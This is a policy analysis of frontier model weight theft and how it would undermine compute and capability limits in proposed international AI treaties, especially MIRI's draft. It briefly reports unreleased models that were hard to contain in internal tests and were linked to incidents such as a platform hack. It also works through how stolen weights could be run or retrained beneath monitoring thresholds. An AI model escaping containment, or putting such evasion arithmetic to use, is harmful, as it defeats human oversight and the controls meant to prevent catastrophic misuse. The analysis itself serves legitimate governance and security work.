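# Protecting frontier model weights under international AI agreements

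## Model weights, how they leak and what an AI agreement would limit

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights over many steps, and converts the result into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good, and the final weights are saved in a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers to run the model can use it without the developer's permission and train it further to change what it does.

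Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments worry about them most because a model that speeds up ordinary software or biology work may also help someone attack computer networks or build a weapon. Researchers have proposed several kinds of international agreement to restrict frontier models. Most would control things that are large and hard to hide, such as data centres full of specialised chips. A file of weights is much smaller and easier to hide, so many proposals also include weight security, which means protecting the weights from theft and leaks.

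### Costly to make, cheap to copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study led by Sella Nevo at the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes (a thousand tokens make about 750 words). At that price, $78 million would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy of GPT-4. Those models and prices are old, but training still costs far more than running a stolen copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in compute (processing power), data and engineering.

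Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs: compute for inference (running the finished model) and the model's architecture (its internal layout). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Size is the only physical obstacle to stealing frontier weights. They take up terabytes, so a developer can slow theft by limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold them. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second line, but more than eighteen days over a line capped at ten megabits per second, which gives a security team some chance of noticing.

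Nobody can take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. The original stays in place, so the developer may not know about the leak, and each copy is as good as the first. A developer can cut off access to a model over the internet by revoking a key, but it cannot stop the use of a stolen file this way. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to models of the US developer Anthropic, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document.

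Stealing a model's weights also bypasses many of its safeguards. According to the same commentary, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which it offers by invitation only. The difference is that Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Developers train other safeguards into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

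Weights are still easier to protect than algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same compute. Weights are stored in one kind of file, on machines that someone can count. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away.

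### Four ways out of the developer's hands

RAND catalogued 38 methods of attacking model weights. Classifying leaks by who lets the weights out is more useful for an agreement between states, because the remedy depends on who that is.

The familiar case is a break-in by an outsider, who may be a criminal with a stolen password or an intelligence service with a stock of zero-days (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about). Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods likely infeasible for criminals and lesser attackers but feasible for capable states. The most advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years.

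An insider already has access and needs only to misuse it. RAND's catalogue includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate, and the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access is cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. In a talk on data centre and model weight security, Thiergart remarked that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

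Weights can also leak through companies that run a model on a developer's behalf or receive it for testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each additional host has its own staff and security, and RAND warns that one poorly guarded copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. The two leaks that RAND cites both fit this pattern. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers when a copy appeared online in March 2023, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee for the leak of one of its models in January 2024. RAND also notes that developers have much more difficulty protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

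Developers of open-weight models deliberately post the weights for anyone to download. RAND observes that there is then no value in securing particular copies. The practice is now a matter of national strategy as well as company policy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers think this is closing the capability gap with the United States. Security measures cannot prevent deliberate publication, so an agreement meant to stop it needs a rule about what developers may release.

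Distillation falls just outside these four routes. A rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, producing a new set of weights that imitates the original. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder to catch. RAND includes distillation in its list of attack methods. A treaty duty to protect weights would not obviously cover distillation, since no one takes the original weights, so drafters would have to specify whether it does.

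### RAND's five security levels

RAND also supplied the scale used in most later discussion. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and RAND defines each level by the most capable attacker that a system should be able to withstand. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker that the system should withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
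| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
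| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Under RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5 it is enough that one could plausibly claim it can. The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered its lists of measures as a guide for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime,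 which matters for anyone who hopes to write "SL4" into a treaty.

### The levels that developers have reached

In 2024, RAND held that SL5, the top security level, was not yet possible, and Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met even SL3. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a US national programme to make SL5 available as an option. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now provides draft requirements for that level.

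The most useful recent evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 report, which describes protections against "most non-state attackers", including criminal groups and corporate spies. The controls include bandwidth limits of the kind described above, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic says the programme does not cover nation-state attackers with novel chains of zero-days, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. It wrote that defending against such actors would take more than it had so far achieved.

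Anthropic does not say which RAND security level this corresponds to. It is probably above SL2 but short of a full SL3, because SL3 covers insiders and Anthropic excludes those best placed to steal the weights. By Anthropic's own account, it does not meet SL4, which covers attacks by states.

Little had changed by August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeated that sophisticated insiders and nation-states were out of scope, and said that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights against them. Anthropic expected protection to get harder because new data centres were opening at hosts with varying security and attackers' skills were growing faster than defences were maturing. Theft also becomes more attractive as developers close legitimate or semi-legitimate routes to a model's capabilities, including distillation.

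This is one company's partly redacted account of itself, and its judgement of its rivals deserves less weight than its judgement of its own systems. Thiergart noted that developers' actual security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, and Anthropic's admission is consistent with everything else on record. A state negotiating today should assume that a determined intelligence service could steal the weights of any frontier model.

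Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because if one developer slows down for safety, the least careful developers may set the pace. This collective action problem is one reason to look to agreements between states.

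### What the proposed agreements would limit

The proposals fall into four groups according to what they restrict, though several combine more than one restriction.

Most proposed agreements start by limiting training compute. Frontier training needs enormous, visible data centres and chips from a few suppliers, which makes it the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee national rules that apply above a threshold such as 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a training run). Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would go further and enforce a compute ceiling through mechanisms in the chips themselves. These limits need weight security because a party could otherwise steal a model that it is forbidden to train.

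A capability limit restricts what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades and combines compute-based licences with bans on abilities such as AI self-improvement. Under a capability limit, weight security keeps a permitted model away from people who would train it beyond the limit, out of inspectors' sight.

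Other plans accept that leading states will have powerful models and try to stop those models from spreading to dangerous actors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues combine export controls on chips with protection of weights and algorithmic secrets, while rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. Weight security is a central obligation here because the agreement exists to prevent leaks to groups such as terrorists. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the plan needs security strong enough to keep out non-state thieves, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it.

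The last group of proposals would replace separate national development with a joint project. Belfield outlines a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would move frontier training into a few heavily guarded facilities. Agreements with adversaries would come later. Weight security then becomes part of the design of the shared facilities, where a single breach could expose a model that all the partners had built together.

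In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans for halting or restricting AI and concluded that most of them depend on both security measures and limits on open release. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, and call their ratings preliminary. They rated technological readiness as "medium" for weight security, meaning that it still needs significant effort in practice, and "high" for limits on open release, meaning that there is no technological hurdle. Limiting open release, which states could do by law, therefore faces mainly political obstacles, while intrusion and insider theft would remain a problem even if governments agreed on everything.

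An agreement might also lower the level of security its members need. Anthropic's policy would set defences against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible shared regime, so members would not have to defend their weights against one another. If all the most capable states joined, the remaining thieves would mostly be criminals, terrorists and weaker governments, and security nearer SL3 or SL4 might be enough. This depends on members not stealing each other's weights, and a state that relaxed its security too early might not discover a theft for years.

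## Whether a compute or capability limit can survive stolen weights

Limits on AI development apply while a developer is building a model. Theft happens afterwards, when the expensive work is over. That gap gives rise to an argument that no limit can work while laboratories are insecure:

1. A limit governs the making of models.
2. A copy of the weights passes on the finished model without the compute that made it.
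3. Whoever holds the copy can run and adapt it on hardware that nobody monitors.
4. Therefore the limit binds only those who choose to keep it.

Barnett and Scher make the point more mildly, writing that weight theft would "complicate global coordination". Most steps of the full argument are sound, but it is overstated because a thief still cannot easily train the next model. The damage from a theft also depends heavily on which models already exist when the limit takes effect.

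### What a limit applies to

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) provides numbers for testing the argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They call their numbers best guesses. The main ones are:

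- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may post-train an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training of an existing model, and for models that predate the agreement it includes any new training at all.
- Developers must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it.
- Owners must keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

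These limits are strict. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

A limit on training compute does not affect someone who uses stolen weights without training them further. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they used compute as a proxy.

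A capability limit could cover more than a compute limit, since a treaty can ban running a dangerous model as well as building one. The MIRI draft bans both for superintelligence. But regulators can test only the models that developers declare to them, so in practice a capability limit also constrains mainly known developers.

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without needing the compute used to train it. At the speeds assumed in the draft, 16 H100s would need about twenty years to perform 10^25 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models beyond that level by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. A thief with the same 16 chips can avoid those twenty years of computation by copying the weights of one of these models. The thief does not get the training data, the staff or the means of making a better model.

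### Running a stolen model on sixteen chips

The claim about unmonitored hardware needs more checking. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. That much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Two standard eight-chip servers in one building would be exempt, but adding a third would make all three subject to monitoring.

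An H100 commonly has 80 GB of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 GB. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB. It fits, leaving about 280 GB for the text the model is working on.

The holder could also adapt the model through post-training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP would take about 73 days. The holder could post-train the model for a week without breaking any of the draft's training rules. Continuing for another two months without reporting it would breach the duty to report, but no inspector would be there to detect it.

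A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so 10^23 FLOP would be enough to further train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens, or some 12 billion words. That is much less than the original training used, but it is a lot of material for teaching a model one dangerous speciality.

These times are much shorter for bigger hidden clusters. The draft includes estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes reach its thresholds, and of how soon after the agreement took effect governments could register those clusters.

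| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |

Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A hidden cluster well above the 16-chip threshold is therefore plausible, at least for the first few months.

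The example shows that a limit meant to stop training can still allow someone to run a large model. The limit is based on computing speed and ignores memory. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that speed matters more in training, but memory may be the tighter constraint for someone who only wants to run a stolen model. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, has 96 GB of memory and about 15% of an H100's computing speed. A little over a hundred H20s would stay under the draft's limit and have roughly 10,000 GB of memory in total.

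The example does not show that any particular frontier model would fit on 16 H100s. Developers mostly keep the sizes of their closed models secret. A model with five trillion parameters would need about 5,000 GB at one byte per parameter. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce its quality somewhat and still leave it too large. Whoever held the stolen weights could split the model between several small sites. The draft forbids linking chips in this way to get round the limit, but each site would look legal on its own.

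Post-training would also be harder than the arithmetic suggests. Conventional training keeps several extra numbers in memory for every weight, so hardware with just enough memory to run a model has too little to train all of its weights. The holder would have to train a small set of added weights instead, or move data through slower memory, which would take longer. A whistleblower or an intelligence agency might expose the project in the meantime.

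Overall, the claim about unmonitored hardware is sound for models of around a trillion parameters and unproven for the very largest.

### What exists when the limit takes effect

If states adopt a limit before anyone has trained a dangerous model, theft does limited harm. Any model a thief could take is, by assumption, safe enough to run, so the remaining worry is further training. The MIRI draft assumes roughly this situation. It accepts that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and it aims only to prevent large modifications to them. According to the draft, existing models as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by being run.

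Even here, the margin may be small. Barnett and Scher note that governments would have to monitor much smaller amounts of compute if someone could make a model dangerous by fine-tuning it (training it further on a modest amount of new material).

Scher and colleagues concede that a limit is much weaker if it is adopted after dangerous models exist. They write that "governance must apply controls to both inference and training" if an AI could cause catastrophic harm through inference, and they say the same of AI that can do a substantial part of AI development. Their framework concentrates on preventing training. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive, and also harder to verify because inspectors can detect the creation of a new model much more easily than they can tell whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

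Late 2026 looks more like this later stage. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described rapid advances in fields including cybersecurity and AI research, and models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, unproven for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes several serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

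Mills's sources are anonymous, but in the statements quoted in the article, the companies do not deny that such models exist. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer can yet protect its weights against states, so a capable intelligence service may be able to steal a model that is dangerous simply to run.

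More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, have asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has said that it will advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Any resulting limit would freeze development after powerful models were already on the companies' servers. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), who published the MIRI draft in July 2026 under its original title, still considered it technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI capabilities could make it less effective. On Mills's evidence, such advances have already done so.

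A freeze would also make stolen copies more valuable. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one while developers are racing, but it stays at the frontier during a freeze. The draft calls for security standards at monitored facilities, but these cannot recover copies that were already stolen.

The incentive to steal is greatest where an agreement lets a few licensed developers go above the limit. *A Narrow Path* relies on licences, and the MIRI draft would allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A specialised medical model might interest few thieves, but a general-purpose model trained under licence with 10^26 FLOP would be a more attractive target, because its training would have used a hundred times the compute that anyone else could lawfully use. Performing that much computation on sixteen hidden H100s would take two centuries.

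Theft would then be the only quick way for an outsider to get such a model, and the licensed developers would become the obvious target. Companies could create much the same situation without a treaty by keeping their best models for internal use, which Mills reports people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating.

### What a thief still cannot do

Training a successor to a stolen model takes enough compute that the agreement's inspectors should notice. If five states stole the best existing model, each could use it, but none could go far beyond it without risking detection. That constraint is a large part of what matters for an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence. It is much less useful for keeping hacking or weapons expertise away from criminals, who may need only the existing model.

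A limit can still hold back the next generation of models after a theft, so the argument's conclusion is therefore wrong about progress. It is largely right about access, because a limit cannot determine who uses the current generation.

Even without further training, a stolen model may become more useful over time. Scher and colleagues foresee new prompting methods that could make an old model perform much better on some critical measure. Prompting involves no training compute, so none of the draft's FLOP thresholds would apply. The draft would have the coalition's technical body track such discoveries and adjust the thresholds, but this would not affect a copy that had already been stolen.

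The supply of chips limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model. MIRI argues that, without large numbers of AI chips, states outside the agreement could not train frontier models in a reasonable time or run existing high-end models at competitive cost, and that their stock would shrink as chips wore out or became obsolete.

The 16-chip example partly supports this. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. At the speed assumed in the draft, 16 H100s could produce at most about 8,000 tokens a second from a trillion-parameter model, and memory limits would probably keep the actual rate well below that. At a tenth of the maximum, they would still produce about 50 million words a day. That is far too little for a commercial service with millions of users, but ample for a small group planning a cyberattack, which also wouldn't need to match anyone else's costs.

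Governments could try to restrict chips to running approved models. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a list of permitted models, a list of prohibited ones and a cap on model size, and leans towards the first because testers cannot easily rule out dangerous abilities in an unknown model. The chips would have to provide an attestation, a cryptographic statement of which model they were running. Today's proprietary hardware and software make that difficult, and the closest precedent, the digital locks on media and software, has a poor record.

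The bigger problem is that an approved list would not affect chips that nobody monitors, though it would be a real obstacle to running a stolen model in a declared data centre. A thief using unmonitored chips would also leave out any classifiers that screen for banned work. Scher concludes that, because inference needs relatively few chips, screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

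One of the simpler tools in the MIRI draft is for inspectors to connect chips with low-bandwidth cables, which, with 2025 methods, would allow inference but prevent training. This does not help when weights are stolen, because a stolen model could run on that hardware as easily as a permitted one.

Chips with built-in controls might eventually close part of the gap. Scher and colleagues think that reliable controls could take another two to five years to develop. Replacing the existing stock of chips might then take about four years, though they are hopeful that engineers could retrofit chips that are already tracked in one or two. A thief with older, untracked chips could keep using the stolen weights until the chips wore out.

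### When a stolen model can do AI research

A stolen model does not advance by itself, but as models learn to do AI research, whoever holds one can increasingly use it to develop a better one. The MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher examined how states could verify such restrictions and concluded that automating the forbidden research would usually require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Once models reach that level, a secret project that has the weights still needs compute but no longer needs human experts.

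Stolen models that can do AI research remove one of the better safeguards, which is that governments can monitor and deter human researchers. Scher estimates that the people relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to track many of them. Most people and companies also obey the law. Scher guesses informally that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. The threat of prison or a lost career would not deter copies of a stolen model, which are also much harder to find than human researchers.

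A project needs both weights and chips, so denying it either would stop it. Weight security could therefore still stop a project that chip monitoring misses, but neither barrier looks strong against a capable state. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, half the amount the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and also doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. A criminal group would have more trouble stealing the weights, though perhaps not evading chip monitoring.

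A shortage of compute might still slow the project down. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test the promising ones on bigger clusters, which are easier to detect. There is no public answer to how much a shortage would hold back frontier research, and studies of automated research have reached different conclusions. A limit could survive the theft of a model that does good research if compute is a severe bottleneck, but if the bottleneck is mild, a single theft might be enough to restart the progress that the agreement was meant to stop.

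### How stolen methods weaken a compute limit

A compute limit works only if a given number of FLOP produces a roughly known level of capability. Algorithmic secrets change that relationship, and Barnett and Scher think developers probably neglect the security of these secrets more than they neglect the security of weights.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single discovery can reduce it by more. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress.

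Suppose a leading developer's secret methods are two years ahead of the public ones, making them nine times as efficient. Someone who stole them could do with 10^24 FLOP what would otherwise take 9 × 10^24. On 16 unmonitored H100s, they could reach in about 81 days a level of capability that would take two years with public methods. That run would use only about 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold at which the draft bans training.

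A thief who steals a training method, rather than the weights of one model, can improve every model it trains from then on. Governments could respond only by lowering the thresholds for everyone. The draft lets the head of the technical body lower them immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs approval from the United States and China. But to keep up with a threefold improvement each year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about two H100s after two years and a fifth of one after four. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the limit would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

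To address this, the draft would restrict the research that produces such improvements. If that succeeded, public methods would largely stop improving, and the secrets laboratories already hold would become one of the main remaining ways to get more out of limited compute. A thief who stole a proven method would also avoid the large experiments that might expose a secret project.

A thief would still face some limits. Several of the most important algorithmic innovations behave differently at small and large scales, so a small hidden cluster might not get their full benefit. On monitored clusters, any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods, and inspectors would review the code. MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research before better algorithms cancelled out the coalition's advantage in compute. That estimate assumes the state does the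 research itself, so a successful theft could make the wait much shorter.

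## What draft treaties require states to do about weights

Researchers and campaigners wrote the existing draft treaties to show what an agreement could contain, and no state has adopted any of them. The most detailed, MIRI's, would halt frontier training. It has elaborate rules for chips but almost none for securing existing models. Proposals that would allow supervised frontier training are usually less detailed, but some make security a condition of training.

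### Copies in the hands of inspectors

The word "weights" occurs only once in the MIRI draft's fifteen articles, in the definition of a training run. The provisions that affect weights use other terms, such as "checkpoints", "models" and "sensitive information".

Several requirements on weights appear in Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers training. The treaty would create a technical body that answers to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Parties must report larger training runs to this body in advance and include all the training code and data. On request, they must also hand over the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The technical body could therefore end up holding weights from every developer that trains under the agreement, which would make it a target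 for thieves.

The draft addresses that danger in one sentence, which states that the body "will maintain robust security practices". It doesn't define "robust", refer to a scale such as RAND's, or provide for outside audits. The Council can recall the body's head, so the United States and China could act if they thought the body's security was poor. Other parties would have no vote, even though the body might also hold their developers' models.

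The rules for visitors are more concrete. Staff of the technical body may look at training data only under supervision, with logs of their access and protections against copying. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the training facility. This ban is the clearest safeguard for weights in the draft. However, Article XIII allows the body's officials to test models at its own premises, so some copies would presumably have to leave the developer's site. The draft leaves the details of how checkpoints would reach the body to a future annex.

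Article XIII also stops states from using the tests to acquire each other's models. Parties may receive a summary of the results, but they "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees.

Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, without filtering or withholding any of it. If a checkpoint counts as information, Article X would give both countries the weights that Article XIII denies them. Lawyers often settle such conflicts by preferring the more specific rule, which here would be Article XIII. Even then, the training code and data would be exposed, because Article XIII protects models by name and mentions other sensitive information only in general terms.

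A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, mostly avoids this conflict. It has the same training thresholds and appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would set up an International Superintelligence Agency under a fifteen-member council. The agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, and would then give the parties enough information to judge whether one had occurred.

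The sister text is weaker in other respects. Its training article does not ban inspectors from removing storage devices. It also lets the agency check a data centre's past activity by rerunning declared workloads at an agency facility, which for a closed model would mean bringing the weights there. Scher and colleagues keep the reruns but do not say where they would take place. Each text has a safeguard that the other lacks, and a drafter could combine them in a few lines.

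### A register for chips and none for models

The MIRI draft is far stricter about hardware. Within 120 days, each party must give the technical body a register of its larger chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips requires 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until the body has certified its destruction. Sales to states outside the agreement face a presumption of denial.

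These rules have no equivalent for weights. No article requires a party to list the closed models its companies hold, to give notice when a company copies one to another data centre, or to prove that it has deleted one. A party would normally be refused permission to ship a server full of AI chips to a non-member, but it would break no explicit rule by sending the same country the weights of a model trained before the agreement.

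The draft has a similar gap on publication. It allows the use of weights that are already public, but no article stops a developer from publishing more weights later. A company could post its best pre-agreement model online the day after the treaty took effect, unless its own government objected. This looks like an oversight, since three of the draft's four authors had earlier concluded that most plans for a halt depend on restricting open release.

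Article VII covers the monitoring of how data centres use their chips. MIRI's summary of May 2026 describes the technical body as coordinating "fit-for-purpose security standards at monitored facilities", but Article VII contains no such duty. It mentions security protocols only for inspectors' access to sensitive sites, where the technical body might rely more on automated checks and less on visits by foreigners. An appendix requires monitored facilities to meet security requirements, but their stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised access and the diversion of chips. MIRI calls the summary informal and very abbreviated, so the draft's own wording should count for more.

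Article VII allows the technical body to rule out training by limiting the bandwidth between chips and the data centre's network, which might also hinder theft by slowing down anyone copying weights. However, the draft gives no figure for the limit. Its definition of a networked cluster uses a bandwidth of 25 gigabits per second, and at that rate two terabytes of weights would take less than eleven minutes to copy. Limits designed to prevent training may do little against theft unless drafters also take theft into account when setting them.

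### Whether any article protects existing closed weights

The MIRI draft does not require parties to secure the closed weights that their developers already hold, though several provisions in Articles VIII to XII address closely related matters.

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. Parties must not publish, teach or otherwise share banned research, or provide "controlled tools or chips" for it. The draft doesn't define "controlled tools", so a state might argue that the term covers a model capable of AI research. Article IX requires each party to have a domestic agency that penalises restricted research and maintains secure infrastructure for containing accidental discoveries. A government would therefore have to contain a dangerous training method that a researcher discovered by accident, but would have no matching duty for a dangerous model on a company's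 servers.

Article X protects whistleblowers who report violations such as concealed chips or prohibited training. Poor security is not a violation, so an engineer who reported badly guarded weights would have to rely on the broader category of activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction". The article also provides for challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. An inspection requires credible information about dangerous AI activities, and carelessness with weights would not obviously qualify. It also requires the consent of every Council member, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites.

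Another part of Article X could weaken weight security. It protects "national technical means", the arms control term for a state's own methods of monitoring others, such as satellites. Parties promise not to interfere with one another's technical means or to impede them through deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues took the wording from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but their definition also includes cyber capabilities. Cyber monitoring carries a risk that satellite photography does not, because an intruder who can inspect a server holding weights may also be able to copy them.

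A developer that expelled a foreign intelligence service from its network might then be accused of obstructing verification. It would have a reasonable defence, because the article protects only monitoring that is consistent with international law, and ordinary encryption is hardly deliberate concealment. Still, a treaty that gives spying a recognised role should state plainly that parties may defend their weights against it.

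The enforcement articles target whoever misuses a model. Under Article XI, a party can ask another to clarify an ambiguous situation, and the other must do so within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, call for sanctions or make a state give up hardware. Article XII allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. All of these measures could be used against a thief who used stolen weights for prohibited training, but not against the state whose laboratory lost the weights, because that state would have broken no rule.

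The best argument for an implied duty to protect weights rests on Article I, which requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. A state arguably fails to do so if it lets thieves take a model that would help them build superintelligence. But the later articles define the activities that Article I forbids, and none of them mentions careless storage. Article I also mainly covers what happens inside a party's own borders, and a thief may well be abroad.

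The draft's withdrawal terms have the same omission. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The draft's example of such an asset is chipmaking equipment. Nothing expressly requires the state to delete the weights it holds, including any its spies have collected.

### Security as preparation for a treaty

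An appendix to the MIRI draft lists non-binding steps that governments could take straight away. One is to "enhance security for current and future AI projects" so that models don't reach terrorists or rogue states. Another is for the United States and China to develop standards for open-weight models that might help someone make biological or similar weapons.

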